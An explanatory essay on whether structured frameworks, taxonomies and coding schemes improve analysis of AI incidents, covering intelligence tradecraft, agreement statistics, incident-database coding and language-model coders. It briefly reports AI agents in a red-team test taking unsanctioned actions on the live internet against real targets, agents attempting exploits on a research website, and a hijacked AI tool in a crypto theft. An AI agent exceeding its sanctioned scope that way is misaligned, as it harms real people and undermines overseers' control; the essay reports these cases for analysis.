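# Do structured analytic frameworks improve the analysis of AI incidents and misuse?

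## What structured frameworks are and how to tell whether they help

A structured framework is any fixed set of steps, categories or fields that an analyst must follow or fill in. Examples include an accident investigator's list of possible causes and a teacher's sheet of criteria for marking essays. People who study the failures and misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) use many such frameworks, including taxonomies (fixed lists of categories for coding cases), matrices for comparing explanations, scoring rubrics and report templates. Designers of these frameworks usually hope to reduce bias, and readers of the finished analysis tend to assume that they have. A framework helps if an analyst using it gets closer to the truth than an equally able analyst without it, which has to be tested. Researchers have done this mostly outside AI, with intelligence analysts, accident investigators and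 forecasters. Direct tests on AI cases are few and small.

### The material

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. One example is incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit reports to. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. The city reported six passengers on board, no injuries, and a cause still "unknown". Anyone who classifies this incident must still decide whether hitting the wall counts as a harm or a near miss, and whether the software failed or made a sound evasive move without enough room.

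A red-team report records deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail or cause harm, and what they found. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents on two hacking challenges with the models' safety filters turned off. Across 122 attempts, the testers found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at what were in practice real people and organisations, according to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). The actions failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. It asked readers to treat the episode with "caution and nuance", in part because of how it had designed the test. An analyst of such a report must decide how serious the behaviour was and how far it would recur outside the test. Because these agents acted on the live internet, a database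 editor could reasonably file the test as an incident too.

Misuse attribution is a judgement about who misused an AI system and how much the system contributed. Around 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Within days, the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It named a hacking group, TraderTraitor, and published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen funds (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, described the hijacking of an AI tool as one step in the attack. The FBI's attribution covers who was responsible, but how much the hijacked tool contributed is a separate judgement.

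### Where structured techniques came from

Intelligence agencies developed many of the frameworks that researchers have since tested. They call them "structured analytic techniques", meaning named step-by-step procedures for reasoning about evidence. The term is narrower than "structured framework", which also covers tools such as lists of harm categories that give the analyst no procedure for weighing evidence. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes the most commonly used techniques. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what their conclusion takes for granted and question each item. In structured brainstorming, a group generates ideas by a set procedure before anyone settles on a view. Indicators are observable signs that analysts choose in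 advance and review at intervals to detect changes. In the best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst uses a matrix to rate each item of evidence against each rival explanation, then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Much of this goes back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer whose interest began with the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector suspected of being a planted source of disinformation. Heuer concluded that American intelligence had made too little effort to find other explanations for the suspicious events around Nosenko. Psychologists would call this error confirmation bias, which means relying on evidence that fits a favoured hypothesis and neglecting evidence against it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) drew on experimental psychology to argue that people build mental models and take in new information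 through them. Good intentions are therefore a poor defence against such errors, so Heuer proposed procedures that analysts could apply to their own reasoning.

The book did not persuade everyone at first. A colleague acknowledged in its introduction that many CIA officers were sceptical of treatises on how analysts know things. The techniques remained optional for some years.

Two failures changed that: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the case for invading Iraq in 2003, which relied on an October 2002 US estimate about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. A Senate committee, quoted in a separate RAND study, found that most of the estimate's major judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee particularly blamed analytic tradecraft, the agencies' term for working methods.

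Sections 1017 and 1019 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 set general requirements for analysis without naming any technique. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to make sure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions, as appropriate. (The Act also calls this "red-team analysis", which here means challenging a colleague's draft, not attacking an AI model.) Section 1019 requires somebody to ensure that finished intelligence meets "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, and other scholars write that the Act mandated structured techniques. The push towards particular procedures instead came through training courses and the Director's own standards, which require analysts to use methods that reveal and reduce bias.

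Section 1019 also lists what reviewers of finished intelligence should check: whether the product drew on all available sources, described their reliability, expressed uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumption, and included alternative analyses where appropriate. The list does not include whether the judgement turned out to be right. A decade later, Artner and colleagues found that in practice the agencies also did not try to assess the accuracy of their output, though they regularly graded samples of it for quality.

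The techniques spread anyway. By 2011 they were taught in introductory classes for US analysts and in university programmes, according to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow*. The National Academies called Heuer's success in getting the agencies to accept them remarkable. The U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence* provisions include a 2022 requirement for training in analytic standards, which Congress amended in December 2025. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) still recommend the techniques but want them better aligned with forecasting methods.

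The use of structured techniques lagged behind their promotion, at least in 2013 and 2014. Artner and colleagues read three small batches of finished papers from those years, 63 in all, and found some sign of a structured technique in 18.

### What supporters and sceptics expect

The argument for structured frameworks is that they interrupt a biased judgement as it develops. An analyst forms a view early, finds material that fits it, and stops looking. A framework interrupts this at a fixed point, for example with a form field for a second explanation, which someone then has to think of. Heuer considered the benefit close to self-evident. In August 2010, members of an online discussion suggested testing ACH by experiment. Heuer asked in reply whether common sense was not enough, since analysts who start from a set of hypotheses will surely do better on average than analysts who weigh the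 pros and cons of one.

Supporters' second argument does not depend on accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that structured methods are valuable mainly because they produce reasoning that others can inspect and defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can revisit as events develop. Reviewers can also use it to show analysts where their reasoning went wrong, which helps them improve.

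Sceptics accept that analysts are biased but doubt that the steps remove the bias. Most frameworks leave the person filling in the form to decide what counts as "consistent", "severe" or "contributing". An analyst's preference for a conclusion can then bias the individual entries, where it is harder to spot and looks more objective. Each loosely defined step is also another point at which two analysts can disagree. Following a procedure may also create unwarranted confidence in the result.

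Artner and colleagues heard in nearly all of their unclassified interviews that many analysts find structured techniques too slow, especially for reports due the same day. Advocates answer that analysts recover this time later, when editing and getting colleagues to sign off. Other critics say the techniques displace expert intuition or cannot keep up with a fast-moving situation. Artner and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to structure but warn that it is unlikely to help once it becomes a "box-checking" exercise. They also cite academic studies of the devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's view. In some of these studies, the exercise made people more confident in their original view.

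Supporters predict that analysts with a framework will reach more accurate conclusions than comparable analysts without one, while sceptics predict that they will reach much the same conclusions but with more time and paperwork. Both mechanisms are plausible, and argument alone will not settle which prediction is right. The National Research Council committee took that position in its 2011 volume. After hearing presentations in favour of wider use, it answered that all methods should be evaluated on basic science and on performance, "in conditions as close as possible to those faced by analysts".

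### Accuracy, coherence, agreement and rated quality

Performance can mean at least four things, and a framework may improve one of them while doing nothing for the rest.

**Accuracy** is how close a judgement is to the ground truth, the known correct answer. For probabilities, the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average gap between the probability an analyst gives and the true value, which is 100% for a true claim and 0% for a false one. An analyst who gives 70% to a true claim and 20% to a false one is off by 30 and 20 points, for a mean absolute error of 25. Answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question always scores 50, so that score is a useful benchmark for judgements that carry no information.

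**Coherence** is whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst of the Toyooka bus case gives 50% to a software fault, 30% to an error by the safety officer, 25% to a mechanical fault and 35% to everything else. These add up to 140%, so if exactly one of the four is the main cause, at least one figure must be too high. We can check this without knowing the actual cause. However, coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as when an analyst puts 97% on the wrong cause and 1% on each of the others.

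When people break the rule, they usually give more probability to the parts than to the whole. Mandel and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which undergraduates estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. When the students judged attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by others separately, the two estimates added up, on average, to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. An incident template that splits "system failure" into five sub-causes, each with its own probability field, may well inflate the total in the same way.

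**Agreement** is how often two raters give the same answer. The raw percentage can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers correct it for the agreement they would expect by chance. The most common corrected measure is kappa.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents. Each marks 10 of them "severe", and they coincide on 5.

| | Second coder: severe | Second coder: not severe | Total |
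|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: severe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **First coder: not severe** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 5 + 85 = 90 incidents, so raw agreement is 90%. But each coder uses "severe" only a tenth of the time. If both scattered their labels at random at those rates, they would both say "severe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of incidents and both say "not severe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance alone would give 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the coders actually covered:

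kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, 0.44 describes the coders' agreement better than 90% does, because they agreed on a third of the 15 incidents that either of them thought severe. If the second coder had read nothing and marked every incident "not severe", raw agreement with the first coder would still be 90%, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 90%, so kappa would be zero.

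**Rated quality of reasoning** is a score that judges give to the analysis itself, for instance for clear sourcing or honest treatment of uncertainty. The reviews under the 2004 Act are of this kind. Ratings are practical because judges can score a report the day it is finished, but they can be circular. If judges give points for considering alternative explanations and the template has a box with that heading, the template will raise the score whether or not anyone thought harder.

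### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Low agreement means that coders are making errors, because when two coders answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong. The ten disagreements in the table therefore include ten errors. Both coders could also be wrong about any of the other 90 incidents, and kappa would not reflect this, so high agreement does not show that their answers are accurate.

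Coders can make the same mistake because they read the same news story or copy the same database field. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Automated driving systems* page lists "Bus passengers" as the affected party in the Toyooka crash, although the city said the passengers were unhurt. That is defensible if "affected" includes being on board. But if two coders relied on that field alone to record who suffered harm, both could write "passengers" and agree on an answer that contradicts the city's account.

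A framework can make coders agree without improving their analysis. The OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, concerns an autonomous bus that hit two pedestrians. The AI had detected people ahead and the bus had switched to manual operation before the collision, which may have been caused by human error. One coder may decide this was not an AI incident because a person was driving, while another may count it as one because the handover from machine to person was part of how the accident happened. Adding the rule "if the vehicle was in manual mode, code as human error" to the coding manual would remove the disagreement and raise kappa towards 1, but it would not show whether the handover contributed to the crash.

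A study of AI incidents that reports only kappa therefore leaves the main question open, but often there is no ground truth to measure accuracy against. Sometimes the facts are not yet known, as in Toyooka, or the people reporting them cannot confirm them. When AI agents from a safety-testing firm attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026, Epoch did not name the models in its account because it had not verified which ones were involved and did not want to misattribute the behaviour. Many entries rest on press reports and legal claims, and the database's editors mark this in the titles. In the list of new entries in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), "reportedly" and "allegedly" appear in most lines, with a warning that some titles may change as editors review older records.

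Counts have the same weakness. Atherton explains that a cluster of cases from Kosovo in that batch came partly from a deliberate search of local coverage, and that the groupings do not measure how often harms occur. An analyst could code every entry correctly and still not know whether such incidents were becoming more common.

Two further obstacles would remain even if every document were available. Whether an incident is "severe" has no correct answer until somebody defines the term, and the answer then depends largely on the definition. An AI system's contribution to a crime depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes.

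Researchers get round this by building cases with known answers. Mandel and colleagues gave analysts a fictional detainee who belonged to one of four tribes. They told the analysts each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were within each tribe, and which of those traits the detainee had. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate the right answer from this information. If the traits are treated as independent, the detainee most likely came from a tribe with 30% of the population. The probability is about 46%, compared with about 31% for the largest tribe, which had 45% of the population. Researchers can then easily compute the mean absolute error of the analysts' estimates. Such cases are less realistic, though, because incident analysts don't get exact frequencies.

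### What a control group adds

Most of the praise for structured techniques comes from people who adopted them and liked the results. Artner and colleagues heard of regional offices that used them widely on hard problems, "reportedly with good results". Such impressions deserve some weight, but they don't show whether the technique caused the improvement or something else did, such as analysts gaining experience or editors growing stricter after a scandal. Organisations also tend to adopt new methods just after a spectacular failure, and an ordinary year usually follows a terrible one whatever they do.

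Comparing reports written with and without a technique is better, but it does not remove the problem. In the sample that Artner and colleagues reviewed, papers that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements. But the analysts who wrote the papers, or their managers, had chosen when to use a technique, and the papers that used one dealt with broad strategic issues, where it is natural to discuss several outcomes. Many of the techniques were scenario exercises, which are designed to produce several outcomes. The reviewers were also rating quality, and they said the sample was too small to generalise from.

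Their sample is also limited as evidence about AI incidents. Intelligence analysts distinguish mysteries, which are questions about a future that is still undecided, from puzzles, which have a factual answer that enough evidence would reveal. Every paper in the sample that used a structured technique addressed a mystery, but questions such as why a bus hit a wall or who broke into an exchange are puzzles.

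A control group deals with the problem of choice. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, to two groups. One group took its scheduled ACH training and then had to use the method on the tribe problem. The other worked on the same problem first, using any approach they liked, and took the training afterwards. Random assignment meant that ability and experience should differ between the groups only by luck, so a clear gap in error could be attributed to the training and the method together. The analysts without ACH were slightly more accurate, which the trainers could not have discovered by testing only the analysts they had trained.

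A team that codes AI incidents could run a version of this in a week or two. It would need older cases whose official investigations have closed, with the findings removed from the files. Half the coders, chosen at random, would use the template. The other half would get the same files and the same number of hours, but no template. The hours need to match because a template might help only by making people spend longer on each case.

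## Coding an incident for a database

In 2025, an AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. To enter this in an incident database, someone has to use the reports to fill in fields for the date, the parties involved, the type of harm, the cause, and perhaps a severity rating. Researchers call this coding. They then count the coded entries to find out which harms are common or growing, so coding errors carry over into those findings.

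Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded the chips case and 1,330 other incidents involving children. They explained their choices, so the chips case is a good one to follow through the procedure.

### What counts as one incident

A coder must first decide whether the event belongs in the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives that database's working definition of an incident: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The chips case clearly fits. The OECD's definition is narrower. It requires the AI system to have led to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The student suffered no bodily injury, so the case qualifies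 only if the coder thinks the handcuffing violated the student's rights. Otherwise it is at most a "hazard", the OECD's word for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incidents and near misses as an unsolved problem in the field.

Other entries are doubtful because no AI application caused the harm they record. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that AIAAIC, another public repository, lists smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data centre.

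The editor must next decide where one incident ends and another begins. Suppose the same detector flags another student's snack a month later. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, would call this a "variant" if it had the same causes, similar harms and the same system. Press reports often lack the technical detail to show whether the causes were the same. Other cases have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders cannot say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. An editor could also justify recording the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

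Decisions about what counts as a separate incident can change the total enormously. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

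The duplicates come largely from how the OECD collects reports. Its monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial platform, and language models classify which clusters describe an incident. The software works in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears two weeks after the event may become a new incident. At the AI Incident Database, human editors review public submissions and merge reports of the same event, but they sometimes accept an entry that summarises a whole pattern. For the same chatbot question, the database had 12 matching entries for 2025, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

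### Categories, severity and disagreement

Once the reports are collected, the coder assigns categories. In Jiao and colleagues' project, two team members coded each incident independently, except in an initial pilot batch. They recorded one harm to the individual, one harm to the wider population, and one primary "failure mode", meaning how the system or the people around it failed. For the chips case, they recorded the individual harm as loss of rights and freedoms rather than physical harm, because nobody was injured. The population-level harm was erosion of due process, and the failure mode was "general robustness and reliability failure", because the detector had made a mistake.

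The last of these codes shows a drawback that a fixed rule can have. When several things went wrong, the coders had to pick the one closest to the harm, so they coded this case as unreliable technology and noted the lack of a human check before the armed response only as a contributing failure, which is not counted. Yet Jiao and colleagues themselves call the detector's error ordinary and blame the severity on the school's escalation procedure. The rule makes the coding more uniform, but the counts of failure modes omit what the researchers considered most important about the case.

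Severity is even harder to code. Their scheme has no severity scale, but the one on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page is typical. It classes limited damage to civil liberties as "minor" and material damage as "moderate". An incident is "severe" if a small number of people were, or almost were, gravely injured or killed. A coder thinking about the handcuffs would choose minor or moderate. Another coder, thinking about armed officers who had been told that a teenager had a gun, could reasonably choose severe. The scale allows the second coder to consider what almost happened, but no press report can show how close it came to happening.

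Research teams usually settle such disagreements by discussion and publish the result as a "consensus label". For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents in weekly batches and met after each batch to resolve differences. Discussion is good at catching slips, such as a paragraph that one coder missed, but it is much less likely to expose an assumption that both coders share. One coder may also win the argument just by being more confident. A reader who sees the consensus label "moderate" in the database cannot tell that one coder had written "severe" unless the team also publishes the first-round labels, which would take almost no extra work.

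### How the main schemes handle uncertainty

The harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and a random sample then goes through quality control. In many fields, annotators who cannot tell may choose "unclear". CSET repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to reduce differences between annotators. Paeth and colleagues report that the revisions reduced these differences but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience to a case.

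The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes, which news reports rarely describe. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor therefore have experts infer them. The expert first records the system's purpose, which is nearly always known, and then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. The expert uses these incidents and general technical knowledge to infer how the system worked and why it failed. Each label has a "known" or "potential" tag, a supporting passage and a written explanation.

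One example is incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's purpose was translation. The experts identified its method as neural networks, based on a report that Facebook had moved to them. They attributed the error to limited training data and a bias in how that data was distributed, based on what specialists know about machine translation of languages with little training data. That explanation is plausible, but nobody inspected Facebook's system. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of all labels were marked only as "potential".

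The tags are a strength of this scheme, since most databases don't distinguish guesses from facts. The lookup step is riskier because an expert's wrong guess about one translation system becomes a reason to give the next one the same label. Coders would then agree more and more without learning anything new about the systems. Analysts can limit this effect by counting "known" and "potential" labels separately.

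The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and is meant for people reporting an incident, who may know more than an outside coder. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters indicate whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Reporters can also add details about failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Someone reporting the chips case could therefore record both the false alarm and how people responded to it. But the framework calls for much of this information at the outset, when the reporter may know little about causes. Some legally required forms leave the root cause to a later report.

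Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed two taxonomies for risks in general and later applied them to incidents. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. The domain taxonomy has seven broad categories, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 subcategories. Neither has a tag like "potential", although the software MIT uses to apply them gives each incident a confidence rating.

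Human coders have not kept up with the number of incidents. By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had Goals, Methods and Failures labels. This backlog is the main argument for using language models to code incidents.

### The MIT pilot

MIT's AI Incident Tracker already uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version, which sent the model two requests. The first produced a summary and the categories. The second rated severity using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

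The team then ran a more careful test, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded 10 incidents using only the raw reports. The incidents were chosen so that each of the seven domains appeared at least once. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. Eight language models coded the same incidents with the same instructions, and the team compared each model's answers with the consensus.

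| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Ratings | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of 10 types | 100 | Several matched or beat the human level |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which of the law's four risk tiers applies | 10 | Four of eight did worse than chance |
| Causal | Who or what caused it, whether on purpose, and when | 30 | All eight were clearly above the human level |
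| Domain | One of 7 categories | 10 | Most were near the human level |
| Subdomain | One of 24 subcategories | 10 | Some were about one incident below it |

The "human level" is the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion. For the two taxonomies with ordered categories, MIT measured it with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers reached 0.56 on the EU AI Act risk level. On harm severity they reached 0.31, only modestly better than chance, although both had relevant backgrounds and read the same documents under the same instructions.

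To improve the models' results on the EU AI Act, the team had one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tried each clarification separately and then all five together. With the clarifications combined, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies. The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%.

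The gain from clearer instructions is encouraging, but the test cannot show its true size. The team wrote the clarifications after studying the models' mistakes on these 10 incidents, picked the best of six versions using the same 10, and reported the result on them too. Some of the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. With one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves the match rate by 10 percentage points. MIT acknowledges this and plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for its next study. The team did not test whether the clarifications would also help human coders.

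A model can also beat the human level without being more accurate than either reviewer, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the consensus. Suppose each reviewer gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68%. If their discussions always end on the right answer when at least one of them had it, the consensus will be right 96% of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time will then match the consensus in about 78% of cases, 10 points above the human level.

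The pilot did not measure accuracy either. Its benchmark was the opinion of two people, with no ground truth behind it, although MIT concludes that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". Self-consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a model that repeats itself 94% of the time could be repeating an error. For the EU AI Act tier, which is a legal classification, the team could have got closer to ground truth by asking specialist lawyers. The pilot also had no group that read the reports without the taxonomies, so it can't show whether the taxonomies improve anyone's understanding of an incident.

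### Facts and judgements

Other recent studies also show agreement falling as a field requires more judgement. Jiao and colleagues compared their two coders' labels on 150 randomly chosen incidents before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking cases where the harm was plausible but unconfirmed. The coders had the most trouble with categories that overlap in meaning, such as "improper" and "malicious" use. Mylius likewise found that the software and human readers differed more often on qualitative types of harm than on quantitative ones.

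The counts on the CSETv0 page, which cover 100 incidents coded under an earlier version of the CSET scheme, show something similar. Coders marked the system's causal failure as unknown in 22 incidents and the level of intent as unclear in 24. They never chose "unclear" for whether anyone had died, partly because the instructions tell them to answer "false" when there is no evidence of a death. A death that no journalist reported would therefore also be coded "false".

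Even fields that look factual can require judgement, because coders have to guess when a report leaves out a fact. Coders answered "unclear" for 44 of the 100 incidents when asked whether harm happened or was narrowly avoided. Mengesha and colleagues had three people check whether incidents matched a question about self-driving vehicles. Average agreement was 0.80 on whether the relevant harm had occurred, but only 0.67 on whether the right kind of vehicle was involved. The question covered only vehicles above a certain level of automation, and news stories may well not state that level.

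Better information seems to help a great deal. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers sorted 156 failures in services that run AI models into four root causes, using a rulebook refined on a pilot batch. When the researchers had 31 of the incidents labelled again, the labels agreed closely (kappa 0.89), even though cause is one of the hardest fields to code in the public databases. The engineers had fewer categories and probably much better records than anyone working from press reports, so the study can't show whether the categories or the records made the difference.

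High agreement figures from small samples deserve suspicion. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and one outside engineer agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample, a kappa of 1.00, and treats this as strong evidence that its six categories are unambiguous. But the engineer independently called four of the 20 structurally ambiguous. In two of those, which involved invented legal advice or citations, both coders happened to classify by consequence, and a third could easily have classified by mechanism instead.

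Language models reach levels of agreement similar to people's in these studies. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model that identified the work tasks involved in incidents had a kappa of 0.76 against two researchers' consensus. This was below the researchers' reference level, so they tightened the instructions. Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with individual people, which avoids the problem with MIT's baseline. On whether an incident fully matched their question, the model agreed with people at 0.69 for self-driving vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, while people agreed with each other at 0.56 and 0.68. They warn that they had too few raters to establish that the model is as good as a person. On the narrower question of whether a relevant vehicle harm had occurred, the model did much worse, agreeing with people at 0.51 while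 people agreed with each other at 0.80.

### What no coding scheme can repair

Even a perfect coder would have a skewed sample. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell others. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each of these six filters let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

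The filters also make some cases more likely to be recorded than others. The chips case was very likely to get in because it was sudden, strange and easy to blame on AI, and it happened in an English-speaking country. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the company eventually replaces the model before anyone names the problem. Nobody reports the incident, so coders never get to classify it.

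Reporting to these databases is voluntary, so what gets recorded depends heavily on the habits of a few people. 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. If several of the most active stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any drop in the number of harms.

Relying on the press leaves further gaps. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied how organisations respond to incidents, using 9,705 entries from three databases with one news article for each. They note that an article about a promised fix does not show that anyone carried it out. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that AI developers and the organisations using their systems, which could supply some of the missing detail, seldom disclose incidents themselves. Even compulsory reporting would leave gaps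 because logs, as Paeth and colleagues note, may be incomplete or destroyed.

Searching an incident database by category can miss relevant cases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* selected reports that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics issues, about 210 out of 622. In a random sample of 20 of the remaining reports, 12 also fitted the paper's definitions. If that rate held for all the rest, the selection missed around 250 relevant reports, more than it included. Twenty is a small sample, but the check took little effort and is worth repeating whenever incidents are counted by label.

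### What trend counts can support

Entries in a database can rise because people use AI systems more, because that use causes harm more often, or because a larger share of the harms gets recorded. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. The team then estimated the true figures from OpenAI's published rates and data on chatbot use. It estimated that conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million.

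So the harm probably grew by about 70%, far less than the sixfold or nearly tenfold rise in entries. The share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for the uncertainty, the team estimated a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling, a 10% chance that both were growing, and a 32% chance that the data could not support any classification.

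Once editors have removed duplicates and doubtful entries, a raw count is a reasonable minimum for the number of harms. It can also show whether harms are rising or falling, provided that the database's methods and the share of harms it captures stay roughly constant. If a database records 2% of cases in one year and 4% in the next, its count will double even if the number of harms has not changed. Analysts therefore need some outside evidence about coverage before they conclude that harms have increased, and a measure of how much a technology is used before they conclude that it has become more dangerous.

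Counts are also weak evidence about which risks matter most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking from incident data. Agreement between the two was 0.20, with an interval that included zero. Prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text that a model will read, ranked first among experts but twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among experts and second in the incident data. The experts may be worrying about the wrong risks, but the gap could also come from what gets reported, since a chatbot's false statement is easy to spot and a successful injection may look from outside like an ordinary malfunction.

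Deliberate misuse is the hardest to track this way. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

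## Finding the cause of an incident

Unlike people who classify incidents for a database, investigators usually have the system's logs, its design documents and access to the people who ran it. With these, they can often test explanations of an incident instead of picking the most likely cause category from press reports. Most of the methods for testing explanations come from aviation, heavy industry and medicine. They differ mainly in how far beyond the immediate failure investigators must look.

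### From timeline to conclusion

Most investigations follow similar steps. The investigator establishes a timeline, lists candidate causes, and looks for evidence or runs tests to distinguish between them. The investigator then identifies contributing conditions, which made the event more likely or more harmful but were not enough to produce it, and should also state how certain the conclusion is. The hacking test that went wrong at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 is a good example because both the institute and the developer of the main model have published investigations.

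The timeline began with unusual data transfers, which the institute's security team noticed on 28 July. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the 19 unauthorised actions occurred in 10 runs, and 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

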